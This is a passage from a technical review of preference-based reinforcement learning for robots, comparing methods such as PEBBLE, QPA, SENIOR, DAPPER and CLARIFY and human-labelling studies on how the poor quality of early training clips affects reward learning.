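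The reward formula contains nothing about the task. An arm trained on it reaches more of the table, and it is also rewarded if it bumps the drawer, because a moved drawer is a new state. But it isn't trained to open the drawer and may be no better at doing so. This stage therefore changes the variety of the first clips much more than their quality, and a gain from it would suggest that the problem with those clips was too little variety.

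The later comparisons can't show how large that gain is, because every method in them begins with the exploration stage. Lee and colleagues included it even in the ordinary reinforcement learning runs they used for comparison. PEBBLE beat an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' 2017 method in most of Lee and colleagues' tasks, with the largest gains on the robot arm. Since both methods had explored first, PEBBLE's advantage must come from other differences, such as its reuse of old experience with updated scores.

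Exploration also leaves much room for improvement when queries are few. In runs by Hu and colleagues, PEBBLE reached an average return of 389 on Walker-walk with 100 queries, compared with 949 for a policy trained directly on the true reward. It opened the drawer in 58% of attempts with 3,000 queries. In Muslimani and Taylor's runs, it did so in only 4% with 1,000 queries. The two sets of runs also differ in other settings, so the number of queries may not explain the whole gap.

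Demonstrations are a more direct way to start. An earlier system for Atari games, by Ibarz and colleagues, assumed they were available from the outset, but Lee and colleagues object that suitable ones are often too expensive to obtain. Demonstrations also make it hard to isolate what goes wrong early on, because they change several things at once. A policy that has copied a person opening a drawer is more competent, produces more varied clips and has more data. Other warm starts, such as reward models pre-trained on other tasks or warm-up rewards written by a vision-language model, have the same problem.

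### Telling the reward model that flailing is worthless

Muslimani and Taylor instead use the bad behaviour itself. Their method, Sub-optimal Data Pre-training, has two phases before the first query.

In the first phase, a random policy controls the robot for 50,000 steps. Nobody has to watch the recordings, because the software labels every step with the lowest reward the task can give, usually zero. It trains the reward model to predict these labels. Some labels are slightly too low, since random movement sometimes earns a small reward, but the true rewards were close to zero in the walking and running tasks that Muslimani and Taylor checked.

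The second phase adds the same recordings to the policy's stored experience, and the policy then acts and trains for a while, which shifts its behaviour. The teacher sees only clips recorded after the shift, so no queries are used on the random movements that the reward model already scores as worthless.

The pre-training labels also supply the absolute level of reward that comparisons leave open, because they mark aimless movement as bad in itself.

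Muslimani and Taylor added the two phases to PEBBLE and to three algorithms built on it: RUNE, which explores where reward models disagree; SURF, which labels extra clips automatically; and MRN, which adjusts the reward model according to how well the policy's value estimates fit the preferences. They ran each combination five times on nine tasks with a perfect scripted teacher. These are the final scores for PEBBLE, as average returns for the first four tasks and success rates for the rest:

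| Task | Queries | PEBBLE | PEBBLE with pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole-swingup | 48 | 226 | 534 |
| Walker-walk | 100 | 174 | 490 |
| Cheetah-run | 200 | 583 | 705 |
| Quadruped-walk | 500 | 350 | 753 |
| Window-open | 200 | 34% | 54% |
| Door-lock | 500 | 38% | 80% |
| Door-unlock | 500 | 42% | 80% |
| Drawer-open | 1,000 | 4% | 36% |
| Hammer | 7,500 | 10% | 66% |

Across all four algorithms, they report a significant improvement in 23 of 36 comparisons, counting either the final score or the average over training. This evidence is somewhat weaker than it sounds, because the p-values they list match one-sided tests, which look only for improvement. The drawer result in the table, with a p-value of 0.045, would miss the usual cut-off of 0.05 in a two-sided test. One-sided tests also can't detect harm, so they don't support the claim that the method never significantly hurt performance.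 However, the largest drop, from 62% to 40% on Door-lock with RUNE, is well within the spread between runs, which does support the claim.

More data doesn't explain the gains, because Muslimani and Taylor gave the random recordings to the competing methods as well. Several other checks help to narrow down the cause:

- Using only one of the two phases worked worse than using both.
- Pre-training the reward model on random numbers instead of real recordings gave significantly worse final scores. The reward model therefore has to learn what poor behaviour looks like, and a habit of giving low scores isn't enough.
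- Storing the recordings with a reward of zero, without pre-training the reward model, led to an average return of only 104 on Walker-walk, about a quarter of what the full method achieved.
- Recordings from a related task worked about as well. These came from partly trained policies that scored 15–20% of what a fully trained one does.
- With recordings from a fully trained policy, the method failed, as one would expect when good behaviour gets the worst possible label.

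These results show that low-quality behaviour contains usable information if the software already treats it as low quality. They don't show what would happen if the first clips were better, because the second phase makes the clips different from the random ones but not necessarily good.

Muslimani and Taylor also ran a study with 16 people. Seven labelled clips of a pendulum that had to swing up and balance, and twelve labelled clips of a pole on a moving cart (three people did both). The budgets were 40 and 48 queries, and sessions lasted 60 to 90 minutes. In both tasks, the pre-trained version did significantly better than PEBBLE on the final score or the average over training. On the cart task, it performed about as consistently with people as with the scripted teacher.

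The instructions may have made this possible, because they told participants to prefer the clip in which the pole was higher, even if the robot was behaving badly in both. Pole height is easy to see and tracks progress in these tasks, so people can use it to rank failures. An untrained robot arm's behavior rarely has a feature that is so easy to judge. The researchers had also picked tasks that need few preferences, to keep the sessions short.

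### Asking about what the robot does now

Even after the first clips have become more varied, the software can still choose unhelpful ones for its queries. PEBBLE stores everything the robot has done and draws its queries from the whole collection. Hu and colleagues argue that many of the selected clips show behaviour that the current policy no longer produces, so answers about them may improve the reward model overall but do little for the policy's next update. They call this query-policy misalignment.

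In one illustration, a point had to cross a square to reach a goal, and the software could make only eight queries about clips of five steps each. When it picked clips at random, or picked those on which several reward models disagreed, many of the clips lay away from the policy's current path. Clips from the latest attempts lay close to that path, and the policy learned faster from them.

Hu and colleagues support the idea with a bound. Let $\epsilon$ be the average error of the learned reward in the situations that the current policy visits. Let $\alpha$ be the average error, in those same situations, of the algorithm's estimate of future reward under the learned reward function. Then the total error in judging the current policy is at most

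$$\frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \alpha,$$

where $\gamma$ is now the factor by which the learning algorithm discounts future rewards. With the usual value of 0.99, the reward error counts a hundredfold, while errors in places that the policy never visits don't appear at all.

This is a good argument for accuracy near the current behaviour when judging the policy the robot already has. Improving that policy also requires estimating the value of things the robot doesn't yet do, such as opening the drawer.

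The proposed remedy is to pick pairs at random from only the most recent attempts, ten of them in most tasks. The full method, QPA, also takes half of the policy's training experience from recent attempts and cuts each labelled pair into 20 shorter pairs with the same label.

With 100 queries on Walker-walk, QPA reached an average return of 803, compared with PEBBLE's 389. On Cheetah-run, the figures were 653 and 521. With the robot arm, QPA opened the drawer in 65% of attempts and PEBBLE in 58%, but the standard deviations were above 40 percentage points across five runs, so this is weak evidence that QPA helps with the drawer.

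QPA's scores reflect the combined effect of three changes, but Hu and colleagues also tested PEBBLE with only the new way of picking clips added. This improved learning considerably on Walker-walk, Walker-run and Cheetah-run, without extra data or exploration. When 20% or 50% of QPA's queries came from the whole collection instead of recent attempts, performance declined.

As the policy improves, its recent clips are also its better ones, so leaving out old clips also leaves out worse behaviour. The benefit could come from asking about relevant behaviour, as Hu and colleagues believe, or from asking about better behaviour, and their experiments don't separate the two. At the very start of training the distinction hardly matters, because all the stored clips are recent and poor.

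Narrowing the choice to a handful of consecutive attempts also has a drawback, because the clips tend to look alike. Hu and colleagues found that keeping only five attempts didn't always improve on ten, and suggest that the clips in a pair were then too similar to be informative. The problem would be worse with a human teacher than with a perfect scripted one, because a person would also have trouble telling the clips apart.

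In the QPA paper's one test with human answers, two of the researchers labelled 100 pairs of clips for Cheetah-run, and QPA again learned faster than PEBBLE. The labellers could skip pairs that were hard to judge, and skipped pairs didn't count towards the 100. If recent clips are harder to tell apart, the labellers would have skipped more pairs, but the comparison leaves out the number of skips and so doesn't measure this problem.

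### Picking clips that move differently

*SENIOR* (2025) tries to avoid pairing similar clips by choosing pairs in which both clips contain a lot of movement, but in different directions.

The software first samples pairs at random and gives each one a motion score,

$$m = \frac{1}{\sum_{p_t \in \sigma^1} \hat f_{\sigma^1}(p_t) + \sum_{p_t \in \sigma^2} \hat f_{\sigma^2}(p_t)},$$

where $p_t$ is the position of the gripper at step $t$ and $\hat f_{\sigma}(p_t)$ is an estimate of how densely the gripper's positions in clip $\sigma$ cluster around that point. A gripper that hovers in one place has a high density, which makes $m$ low. A gripper that sweeps across the table has a low density and a high $m$. The software keeps the 30% of pairs with the highest scores.

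Next it finds the main direction of movement in each clip, using principal component analysis, and multiplies the two direction vectors together:

$$d = v^1 \cdot v^2.$$

The software requests feedback on the pairs with the lowest $d$, but the formula as written has a flaw. Principal component analysis finds a line, and the vector along it can point either way. Two clips with the same leftward sweep can therefore get $d = 1$ or $d = -1$ depending on an arbitrary sign, and with $-1$ the software would rank them as the most different pair possible. Taking the absolute value of $d$ would fix this.

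Neither score depends on the task. If the arm waves to the left in one clip and up at the ceiling in the other, the pair scores very high on both, although a labeller who wants the drawer open has no reason to prefer either clip. *SENIOR* claims that picking distinct movements also "implicitly" turns up task-related clips. This doesn't follow from the formulas, so it has to be tested by experiment.

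The method has a second part, which rewards the policy for visiting places that are common in the labelled clips but that it has rarely visited itself. It therefore changes exploration as well as the choice of questions. The experiments used six robot-arm tasks, five runs per method and a perfect scripted teacher, with 250 queries for the first four tasks below and 1,000 for the last two. The success rates are from after a million steps:

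| Task | PEBBLE | QPA | MRN | SENIOR on PEBBLE | SENIOR on MRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Door Lock | 82% | 90% | 60% | 92% | 98% |
| Window Close | 60% | 26% | 66% | 98% | 100% |
| Handle Press | 42% | 80% | 62% | 94% | 100% |
| Window Open | 20% | 36% | 44% | 68% | 90% |
| Door Open | 60% | 60% | 38% | 80% | 100% |
| Door Unlock | 52% | 28% | 52% | 84% | 96% |
| Average | 53% | 53% | 54% | 86% | 97% |

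In these newer runs, QPA's average is no better than PEBBLE's, and QPA does far worse than PEBBLE on Window Close and Door Unlock. Its large gains on walking and running tasks haven't carried over to these arm tasks. Every method in the table starts with PEBBLE's exploration stage, so that stage can't explain *SENIOR*'s lead.

Removing either the selection of distinct clips or the exploration bonus made *SENIOR* learn less efficiently, but with only one of them it still did better than plain MRN. Clip selection accounted for most of the gain on Door Lock, while the exploration bonus was especially helpful on Handle Press. The version with only clip selection is useful for separating the effect of better questions from that of more exploration.

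Picking distinct movements is meant to make questions easy for people, but these experiments can't measure that benefit because a perfect teacher answers every question correctly. The gain from the choice of clips must have come from what the clips contained. Perhaps larger movements cover more of the table, or each answer about a contrasting pair gives the reward model more information. If people also make fewer mistakes on such pairs, the advantage with human teachers would be larger. A further test suggests that accuracy matters a lot, since success rates on Door Lock and Handle Press fell sharply when 10% of the answers were wrong, both with *SENIOR*'s way of picking clips and with QPA.

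*SENIOR* also did best when the policies moved from simulation to a real robot arm, opening a door in 85% of 20 attempts, compared with 50% for PEBBLE. Those policies had trained entirely on scripted answers, so this is evidence about transfer to hardware, not about human labelling.

### Taking the poor clips out

One small experiment in *SENIOR* comes closest to testing whether low quality itself is the problem. On Door Lock and Handle Press, the software ignored queries about clips with low true reward. If poor clips were harmful or useless, ignoring those queries should have helped.

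The filter lowered the success rate in both tasks when combined with *SENIOR*'s way of picking clips, but raised it on Handle Press when combined with QPA. (The paper's discussion prints the abbreviation for the wrong-answer condition here, but its conclusion about low-reward clips only makes sense for the filter.) Poor clips were apparently more useful when the software chose them for distinct movement than when it picked them at random from recent attempts. This fits the view that a lack of difference between clips does more damage than low quality. However, the comparison covers only two tasks, and the filter may also have left the reward model with fewer answers to learn from.

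A cleaner test would save the policy at several points in training, collect pairs of clips from each, and match the sets on how much the two clips in a pair differ in return and which parts of the task the difference involves. It would then train a separate reward model on the same number of answers about each set. Each reward model would be used to train a new policy from scratch, because a policy that continues from a good checkpoint has an advantage regardless of the labels. These experiments instead change the reward model's prior knowledge, the robot's exploration or the choice of clips, and the quality of the early clips changes only as a side effect.

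The scripted teacher would also need to change. B-Pref's threshold for abstaining varies during training. A fixed threshold, based on the smallest difference people can see in the clips, would make the teacher abstain most often when the robot's policy is weakest.

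## Labelling experiments with people

To set such a threshold, researchers have to find out how small a difference people can judge. One way is to show people pairs of clips whose quality is already known. Kadokawa and colleagues did this with a simulated four-legged robot before testing DAPPER, their method for generating queries.

### How small a difference people can judge

The experiment used 25 policies, one for each combination of five body heights between 29 and 61 centimetres and five tilts between −8 and 8 degrees. Each policy was trained until the robot walked with the assigned height and tilt. Five participants then judged the same 105 pairs of clips, each in a different random order. A reference video at the top of the screen showed the target, a robot with a level body 45 centimetres above the ground. The two clips played below it, and the participant chose "Left is better",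 "Right is better" or "Can't decide". Participants were instructed to consider both height and tilt, weighing them as they liked, and to ignore the gait.

To predict how hard each pair would be, the researchers first measured how far each clip was from the target. Write $f_k(\tau)$ for the average value of feature $k$ in clip $\tau$, and $f_k^*$ for its target value. With $|f|$ features (two here), the error of a clip is

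$$d^{\text{pref}}(\tau) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|f|}} \sum_{k=1}^{|f|} \big|f_k(\tau) - f_k^*\big|,$$

and the distance between two clips is the difference between their errors:

$$d^{\text{disc}}(\tau_i, \tau_j) = \big|d^{\text{pref}}(\tau_i) - d^{\text{pref}}(\tau_j)\big|.$$

Both features are on a scale from 0 to 1, which stands for 25 to 65 centimetres of height and −10 to 10 degrees of tilt. Some pairs work out like this:

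| One clip | The other clip | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 61 cm, level | 29 cm, level | 0 |
| 45 cm, level | 53 cm, level | 0.14 |
| 61 cm, level | 61 cm, tilted 8° | 0.28 |
| 45 cm, level | 61 cm, tilted 4° | 0.42 |

The distance between two clips measures how much closer one is than the other to the behaviour the labeller was asked to prefer, not how different the clips look. A robot that walks 16 centimetres too high looks very different from one that walks 16 centimetres too low, but the distance between them is zero because both are off by the same amount.

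Participants couldn't decide on about 60% of the closest pairs. This share fell as the distance grew, and at distances above 0.4 all five participants chose a clip from every pair. When they chose, they picked the clip with the smaller error more than 80% of the time at every distance, and always at distances above 0.3.

The third button probably kept many wrong answers out of the data. If participants had been forced to guess when undecided, their accuracy on the closest pairs could have been as low as 62% (half of the 60% they couldn't decide, plus 80% of the rest). In the B-Pref experiments, wrong answers did more damage than missing ones, so labelling software should let people abstain. Some answers counted as wrong may have been reasonable, because the distance gives height and tilt equal weight, while participants were free to judge mostly by height.

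This is a small study, and its clips are unlike those from early training. Every clip came from a fully trained policy, so the robot walked properly and held one posture throughout. Participants also had a reference video, so they didn't have to imagine the ideal. The study therefore tests only one of the things that make early clips hard to judge, which is that the two clips are about equally good. Without a reference video or a steady posture, people might need a difference larger than 0.4.

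### Producing pairs that people can decide

DAPPER tries to produce pairs that are further apart. To avoid policy bias, the sameness of clips from one slowly changing policy, it starts over with a new policy every time the reward model changes:

1. The software trains a new policy from random weights on the current reward, then adds it to a library of all the policies so far.
2. It makes ten queries, each pairing a clip from the new policy with a clip from an older one.
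3. The labeller answers left, right or "can't decide".
4. The software refits the reward model to the pairs that the labeller could rank. It also retrains a second network, $D$, to predict from two clips whether the labeller will be able to rank them.
5. The next policy starts from random weights again.

The predictions of $D$ have two uses. One is choosing the older policy for each query. The software picks policy $x$ to compare with the new policy $i$ with a probability proportional to

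$$\exp\big(\alpha\, D(\tau_x, \tau_i)\big),$$

so a larger $\alpha$ favours pairs that the labeller should find easy. The other use is in training the new policy, which receives the reward

$$r = (1-\beta)\,R^H + \beta\,R^D.$$

Here $R^H$ is the score from the reward model, and $R^D$ is the average of $D$'s predictions when it compares the new policy's behaviour with each older policy's. With $\beta = 0.6$, as in all the main experiments, the new policy is rewarded more for being easy to rank against older policies than for doing what people have preferred so far.

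The choice of older policies can have had little effect at the published setting of $\alpha = 0.001$. Since $D$ lies between 0 and 1, the easiest policy to compare is at most 0.1% more likely to be chosen than the hardest. Kadokawa and colleagues found that larger values of $\alpha$ gave more distinguishable pairs but slower learning, because the same easy comparisons kept recurring. Unless their code scales the predictions differently, the benefit of $D$ must come almost entirely from the extra reward.

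$D$ learns from whether labellers can state a preference, so the reward should encourage differences that matter to labellers rather than behaviour that is merely odd. One variant instead rewarded policies for being far from earlier ones in height and tilt. This also produced many distinguishable pairs, but the policies explored too much and settled on the target more slowly.

A simulated annotator, rather than a person, answered the queries in these training runs. It picked the clip with the smaller error and abstained whenever the distance was below a threshold of 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4, values taken from the human study. Unlike B-Pref's thresholds, these stay fixed as the policy improves. The annotator abstains on close pairs more often than people, who ranked about 40% of even the closest ones, but it never makes a mistake.

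A run succeeded when the policy's error fell below 0.02, and each run could use up to 2,000 queries. DAPPER needed hundreds, which Kadokawa and colleagues put at about a tenth of what earlier methods required, in a comparison that included PEBBLE, SURF and a basic single-policy method. With the threshold at 0.4, the single-policy method didn't succeed within 2,000 queries, and DAPPER without the extra reward needed more than three times as many queries as the full method. The number of queries also rose when the target involved four or six features of the walk instead of two. A vision-language model standing in for the annotator also abstained less often with DAPPER, on 24% of pairs compared with 47%.

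The researchers also set the threshold to zero, so that the annotator could rank every pair. DAPPER's lead shrank but didn't disappear. More varied clips therefore help even when the questions are no easier to answer, as the theory of coverage predicts. With thresholds well above the human range, DAPPER failed as well.

Poor policies probably contribute to these results. If the threshold is 0.3 and the new policy is almost perfect, with an error of 0.02, the annotator can rank its clip only against one with an error above 0.32. The annotator would abstain when comparing two good policies, so the contrast has to come from the older, worse policies in the library. Hu and colleagues' method would lose this contrast because it draws its pairs only from recent attempts.

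However, the annotator never had to compare clips of a flailing robot, because every policy also had to satisfy hand-written constraints: walk forward at about one metre per second, don't drift sideways or turn, and don't collide with anything. All the methods in the comparison used them. Kadokawa and colleagues say that the constraints make clips easier to judge. With the constraints in place, preferences only had to determine how the robot walks, not whether it does. For the drawer task, an equivalent would be a rule that brings the gripper to the handle before anyone answers a question. Such constraints amount to a warm start, so we can't tell from DAPPER's results how well it would work with an untrained arm. Retraining from scratch also takes 12 to 13 minutes before each batch of ten questions, which take about seven seconds each to answer.

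### Picking clearer pairs from existing clips

If producing new behaviour is impractical, software can still choose better pairs from the clips it has. But choosing them by disagreement between reward models, a common method, can make the labeller's job harder. In *S-EPOA*, Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) prove that disagreement rises as the true returns of two clips get closer, if every reward model misjudges every clip by a random amount of the same typical size. This happens because the logistic curve that converts a gap in returns into a predicted preference is steepest at zero, so an error that moves the prediction a long way for a near-tie hardly changes it for an obvious pair. To a first approximation, the variance of the predictions is almost six times as large for a tie as for a gap of 2.

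This result probably overstates the problem, because reward models usually make larger errors on unfamiliar behaviour, and disagreement is used to find such behaviour. But it fits the observation in B-Pref that choosing pairs by disagreement led to more "equal" answers.

*CLARIFY* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses abstentions to choose clearer pairs from a fixed collection of recordings, so it can't add behaviour that the recordings lack. A neural network represents each clip as a point in space. Training moves two clips apart if the labeller could rank them and together if she skipped the pair. It also groups preferred clips with other preferred clips and rejected clips with other rejected ones. The software then favours pairs at distances where the labeller has usually been able to answer, and among these it picks the ones on which the reward models disagree most. CLARIFY can't improve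 the first batch of questions, which it chooses at random because the network can't be trained until the labeller has answered or skipped some queries.

In the human experiments, the paper's authors did the labelling themselves, comparing 1.5-second clips. They first judged pairs with known differences in return, such as 1, 10 and 30 for a simulated two-legged walker. As the difference grew, they skipped fewer pairs and agreed more often with the true reward. The same pattern appeared in the study with the four-legged robot, which used distance from a target posture instead of return.

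They then compared CLARIFY with OPRL, a method that picks pairs by disagreement alone. For the walker, they gave 100 pieces of feedback in each of three runs per method:

| | CLARIFY | OPRL |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that the labellers could rank | 63% | 53% |
| Agreement with the true reward on those pairs | 87% | 67% |
| Average return of the final policy | 421 | 266 |

At these rates, 100 pairs would yield about 55 right answers and 8 wrong ones with CLARIFY, compared with 36 right and 18 wrong with OPRL. The difference in skipped pairs could be chance, given how much the three runs varied. The gain in accuracy is more convincing. OPRL's labellers got a third of their answers wrong even though they were free to skip, so the gain suggests that ambiguous pairs do a lot of their harm when people answer them instead of skipping.

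These labellers had an advantage over ordinary ones because they knew the tasks and followed written criteria that track parts of the simulator's reward. For the walker, they were to prefer the clip with the more stable stance, then the faster or smoother movement, then the more upright posture. They also presumably hoped their method would win, and the paper doesn't describe hiding from them which method had picked a pair.

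Choosing pairs for clarity alone doesn't work well. In runs with a scripted teacher, Mu and colleagues tried a version that always picked the pairs most likely to be clear. With this version, the robot turned a dial in 61% of attempts, compared with 78% for the full method, and swept an object into its target in 49%, compared with 68%. They suspect the queries became too similar to each other, which was also the drawback of a large $\alpha$ in DAPPER.

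In the scripted experiments, the teacher skipped any pair whose returns differed by less than 50% or 70% of an average clip's return. For three of the nine tasks, Mu and colleagues used higher-quality recordings than an earlier benchmark had, to prevent every method from failing with this teacher. Worse recordings may contain too few pairs that the teacher would rank. They also contain less good behaviour for the final policy to learn from, and the robot can't practise in this setting, so either problem could have caused the failures.

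### Judging outcomes or judging decisions

In all these experiments, "accuracy" means agreement with a score for what happens within the clip. When the robot's policy is poor and little happens, people may be judging something other than what the score measures.

The standard formula, which compares the sums of the rewards within the clips, is called the partial-return model, since a clip covers only part of an attempt. Knox and colleagues proposed an alternative in 2022, the regret model, in which people compare how far the robot's decisions fell short of the best ones available. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, set out both models (RLHF is short for reinforcement learning from human feedback, the wider family of methods). They define the regret of a segment as

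$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big].$$

$V^*(s_t)$ is the return the robot would collect if it acted optimally from state $s_t$ onwards. $Q^*(s_t, a_t)$ is the return if it first takes action $a_t$ and then acts optimally. The regret of an action is $V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$, which is zero for the best action. The regret model uses the same logistic formula as before, with the difference in regret in place of the difference in return, so under this model people tend to prefer the segment with less regret.

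If every action has a predictable result, most of the terms in the sum cancel and leave

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Big].$$

Regret therefore counts the rewards in the clip and also the position in which it leaves the robot.

Suppose the arm loses 1 point per time step until the drawer is open. Two clips of 20 steps both start 25 steps from opening the drawer. In one, the arm heads straight for the handle and ends 5 steps from opening the drawer, while in the other it wanders off and ends 30 steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −20, so the partial-return model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. Their regrets are $-25 - (-20 - 5) = 0$ and $-25 - (-20 - 30) = 25$, so the regret model predicts that practically everyone prefers the clip in which the arm approaches the handle.

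If people judge by regret, many pairs of failures are easier to rank than the partial-return model implies. How much this matters depends on the reward, since one that also counted the distance to the handle would separate these two clips under either model. Two arms that drift about equally far from the handle remain hard to rank under both models.

According to Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, the 2022 work found that the regret model fits people's preferences better and leads to reward models closer to what people want. Their own experiments test whether people can be steered towards one model or the other. Participants played a simple game in which a delivery vehicle crosses a grid. The vehicle is penalised for each move, collects coins and earns a large reward at its destination. Participants first learned these values, then compared pairs of short paths.

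| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the partial return or regret of each path | 39–43 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught people to work it out themselves | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Taught it in one game, then tested in another | 10 | Yes | No |
| Reworded the question | 9 | Yes, slight | Not significant |

The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" The researchers asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage judgments by partial return, and which reflected "better decision-making" to encourage judgments by regret.

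Training people to use regret in one game may have failed to carry over to the next because working out regret is tiring. Participants trained to use regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method. They also had less room to improve, because untrained people's answers already fitted the regret model better than the partial return group's answers fitted the partial return model after training. The researchers suggest teaching people to judge regret by intuition, which seems to come naturally to them.

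Steering people's answers didn't always lead to a better reward model. Training people to use regret helped when the software also assumed regret, but the partial-return version led to poor results in the game where people had been trained. The statistical tests overstate the evidence a little because they treat each person's fifty answers as independent. With nine or ten people per group, a few unusual participants could have had a large effect.

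The experiments provide little evidence about undecidable pairs, because the researchers excluded "can't tell" answers, but they suggest that instructions matter in early training. Christiano and colleagues' instruction to judge only what happens in the clip is close to asking for partial return. If an untrained arm leaves a drawer shut, a labeller who takes this literally will often see nothing good in either clip. She might be able to answer if asked which arm made better decisions. Muslimani and Taylor's instruction to prefer the higher pole may have helped in a similar way. However, the grid experiments did not compare a weak robot with a strong one, so they did not test whether better wording would make early queries useful.

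### What labellers expect the robot to do next

Regret measures a decision against perfect play afterwards, which is a strange assumption to make about a robot that can barely move. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, propose that people judge an action by what they believe this particular robot will do next. In their model, the labeller has some policy in mind, $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, and compares the sums of

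$$A^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t) = Q^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t, a_t) - V^{\pi_{\text{belief}}}(s_t),$$

where $Q$ and $V$ now assume that the robot follows $\pi_{\text{belief}}$. The quantity $A$ is called the advantage, meaning how much better the action is than what that policy would do on average. If the labeller imagines a perfect robot, the model reduces to regret.

They illustrate this with a choice between a risky and a safe action. The safe action ends the attempt with a reward of 0. The risky one leads to a second decision, where the robot either wins and gets 1 or loses and gets −1. A perfect robot always wins, so a labeller who expects perfection should prefer the risky action. But if the robot will choose wrongly 70% of the time, the risky action is worth $0.3 - 0.7 = -0.4$ on average, and her answer teaches it to choose the worse action. Conversely, a labeller who underestimates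 a capable robot will prefer the safe action, so the robot gets 0 when it could have won. Neither clip shows how the second decision turns out, so the labeller has to rely on her beliefs about how well the robot will choose.

Dandekar and colleagues measured the cost of wrong beliefs in a seven-by-seven grid with a goal and some cliffs. The agent moved at random some of the time, and a simulated labeller ranked paths according to how often she thought it would do so. The table gives the average return after training on her answers:

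| Labeller's belief about random moves | Actual rate 0% | Actual rate 10% | Actual rate 30% | Actual rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, for which assuming that it was perfect worked better. Believing that the clumsiest agent was perfect lowered the result by about 1.1 points, while believing that a perfect agent was the clumsiest lowered it by about 4.5. The sizes of these losses depend on where the cliffs are, but they suggest that it isn't always safer to underestimate a robot.

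To see whether beliefs affect real people's answers, the researchers showed participants videos of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched it drive well and overtake a slower car. Another watched it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no introductory video. Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, but in each pair one car was faster and the other more cautious. In one pair, the car overtook a slow driver in one clip and stayed behind in the other.

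People who had seen the crash chose the cautious clip more often than people who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small. In a random pair with one person from each group, the person who had seen the crash would be the more cautious one about 65% of the time, counting ties as half. Neither group differed significantly from the people who had seen no video.

This result warrants caution. Of 259 participants, 113 failed the attention and data-quality checks. The analysis then kept only answers given with the highest confidence, which the researchers defend as a way to remove careless responses. But this filter also removes the pairs that people found hard, which matter most for early training.

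Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers typical clips of the current policy before each round of questions, so that their beliefs about the robot stay current. This could backfire early in training because, in their theory, the labeller should have in mind the best policy that training on her answers could produce, and an untrained robot's behaviour is a poor guide to that. Someone who has just watched an arm knock things over might reward it for staying away from the drawer. It may be better to tell her what robots like this one can usually do after training and which limits, such as a weak gripper, will remain.

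This study changed how good people thought the policy was while keeping the clips the same. None of the human experiments described here varied the policy's actual quality while holding the difference between the clips constant. Kadokawa and colleagues may already have the data for a rough version of that test. Their policies range from an exact match with the target to one that is 16 centimetres too high and tilted by 8 degrees, but the researchers grouped the answers only by the distance between the clips. If, among pairs the same distance apart, people abstained more often when both clips were far from the target than when both were near it, that would mean poor quality itself makes the comparison harder.

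## Training runs with real people

Labelling experiments measure which pairs people find hard to judge. Testing whether a robot can learn despite such pairs requires people to judge pairs throughout a training run, starting when the robot can do almost nothing.

### The first runs

Christiano and colleagues hired contractors to give preference feedback on eight simulated robotics tasks. The contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and then gave 700 answers per task. Each answer took them 3 to 5 seconds, or between 35 minutes and an hour per task. Each policy started from random weights.

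The robots mostly learned anyway. The contractors' answers ranged from half as efficient as a scripted teacher's to equally efficient, depending on the task. But for a four-legged robot called Ant, they worked much better than the scripted answers, apparently because the contractors had been told to prefer clips in which the robot was standing upright. People can see whether a robot is upright even if it can hardly move, so they could use this to rank poor clips.

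A robot can therefore learn from people even when its policy starts out untrained. But these tasks make learning easier. Most involve running or balancing, where almost any movement makes the robot do visibly better or worse, whereas a robot arm can move for hours without touching the drawer it is supposed to open.

Christiano and colleagues also answered queries themselves, to teach behaviours that the simulator's own rewards didn't cover. They taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips with 900 answers, given in less than an hour. In PEBBLE, Lee and colleagues taught the same kind of robot to do a backflip with 50 answers, and a four-legged robot to wave a front leg with 200. At the contractors' pace, 50 answers take about four minutes. PEBBLE's policy had explored before the first query, but the algorithm also reused old experience, so we can't tell whether better early clips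 explain why it needed fewer answers. Neither paper compares its backflip run with a scripted teacher, and the evidence that the robots learned is video of them doing backflips.

### Pre-training on other tasks

None of those behaviours involved handling an object. For robot arms, scripted teachers had answered up to 50,000 queries per task, far more than any person would. Hejna and Sadigh tried to reduce this number by first training the reward model on other tasks. Data from door and window tasks can help a robot learn to open a drawer, since in all of these tasks the robot first moves its gripper to an object and then moves the object.

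They used model-agnostic meta-learning, a general method for finding network weights that adapt quickly. Write $\psi$ for the weights of the reward model, $\mathcal{D}_i$ for the answered queries from earlier task $i$, and $\mathcal{L}$ for the cross-entropy loss on those answers. The update is

$$\psi \leftarrow \psi - \beta\, \nabla_\psi \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(\psi - \alpha \nabla_\psi \mathcal{L}(\psi, \mathcal{D}_i),\; \mathcal{D}_i\big),$$

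where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are step sizes and $\nabla_\psi$ is the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. It is easiest to read from the inside out:

1. Take the current weights $\psi$ and improve them slightly on the answers from task $i$. This gives a set of trial weights for that task.
2. Measure how well the trial weights predict the answers from task $i$.
3. Add up the losses over all $N$ tasks, then change the original $\psi$ so that the trial weights would have done better.

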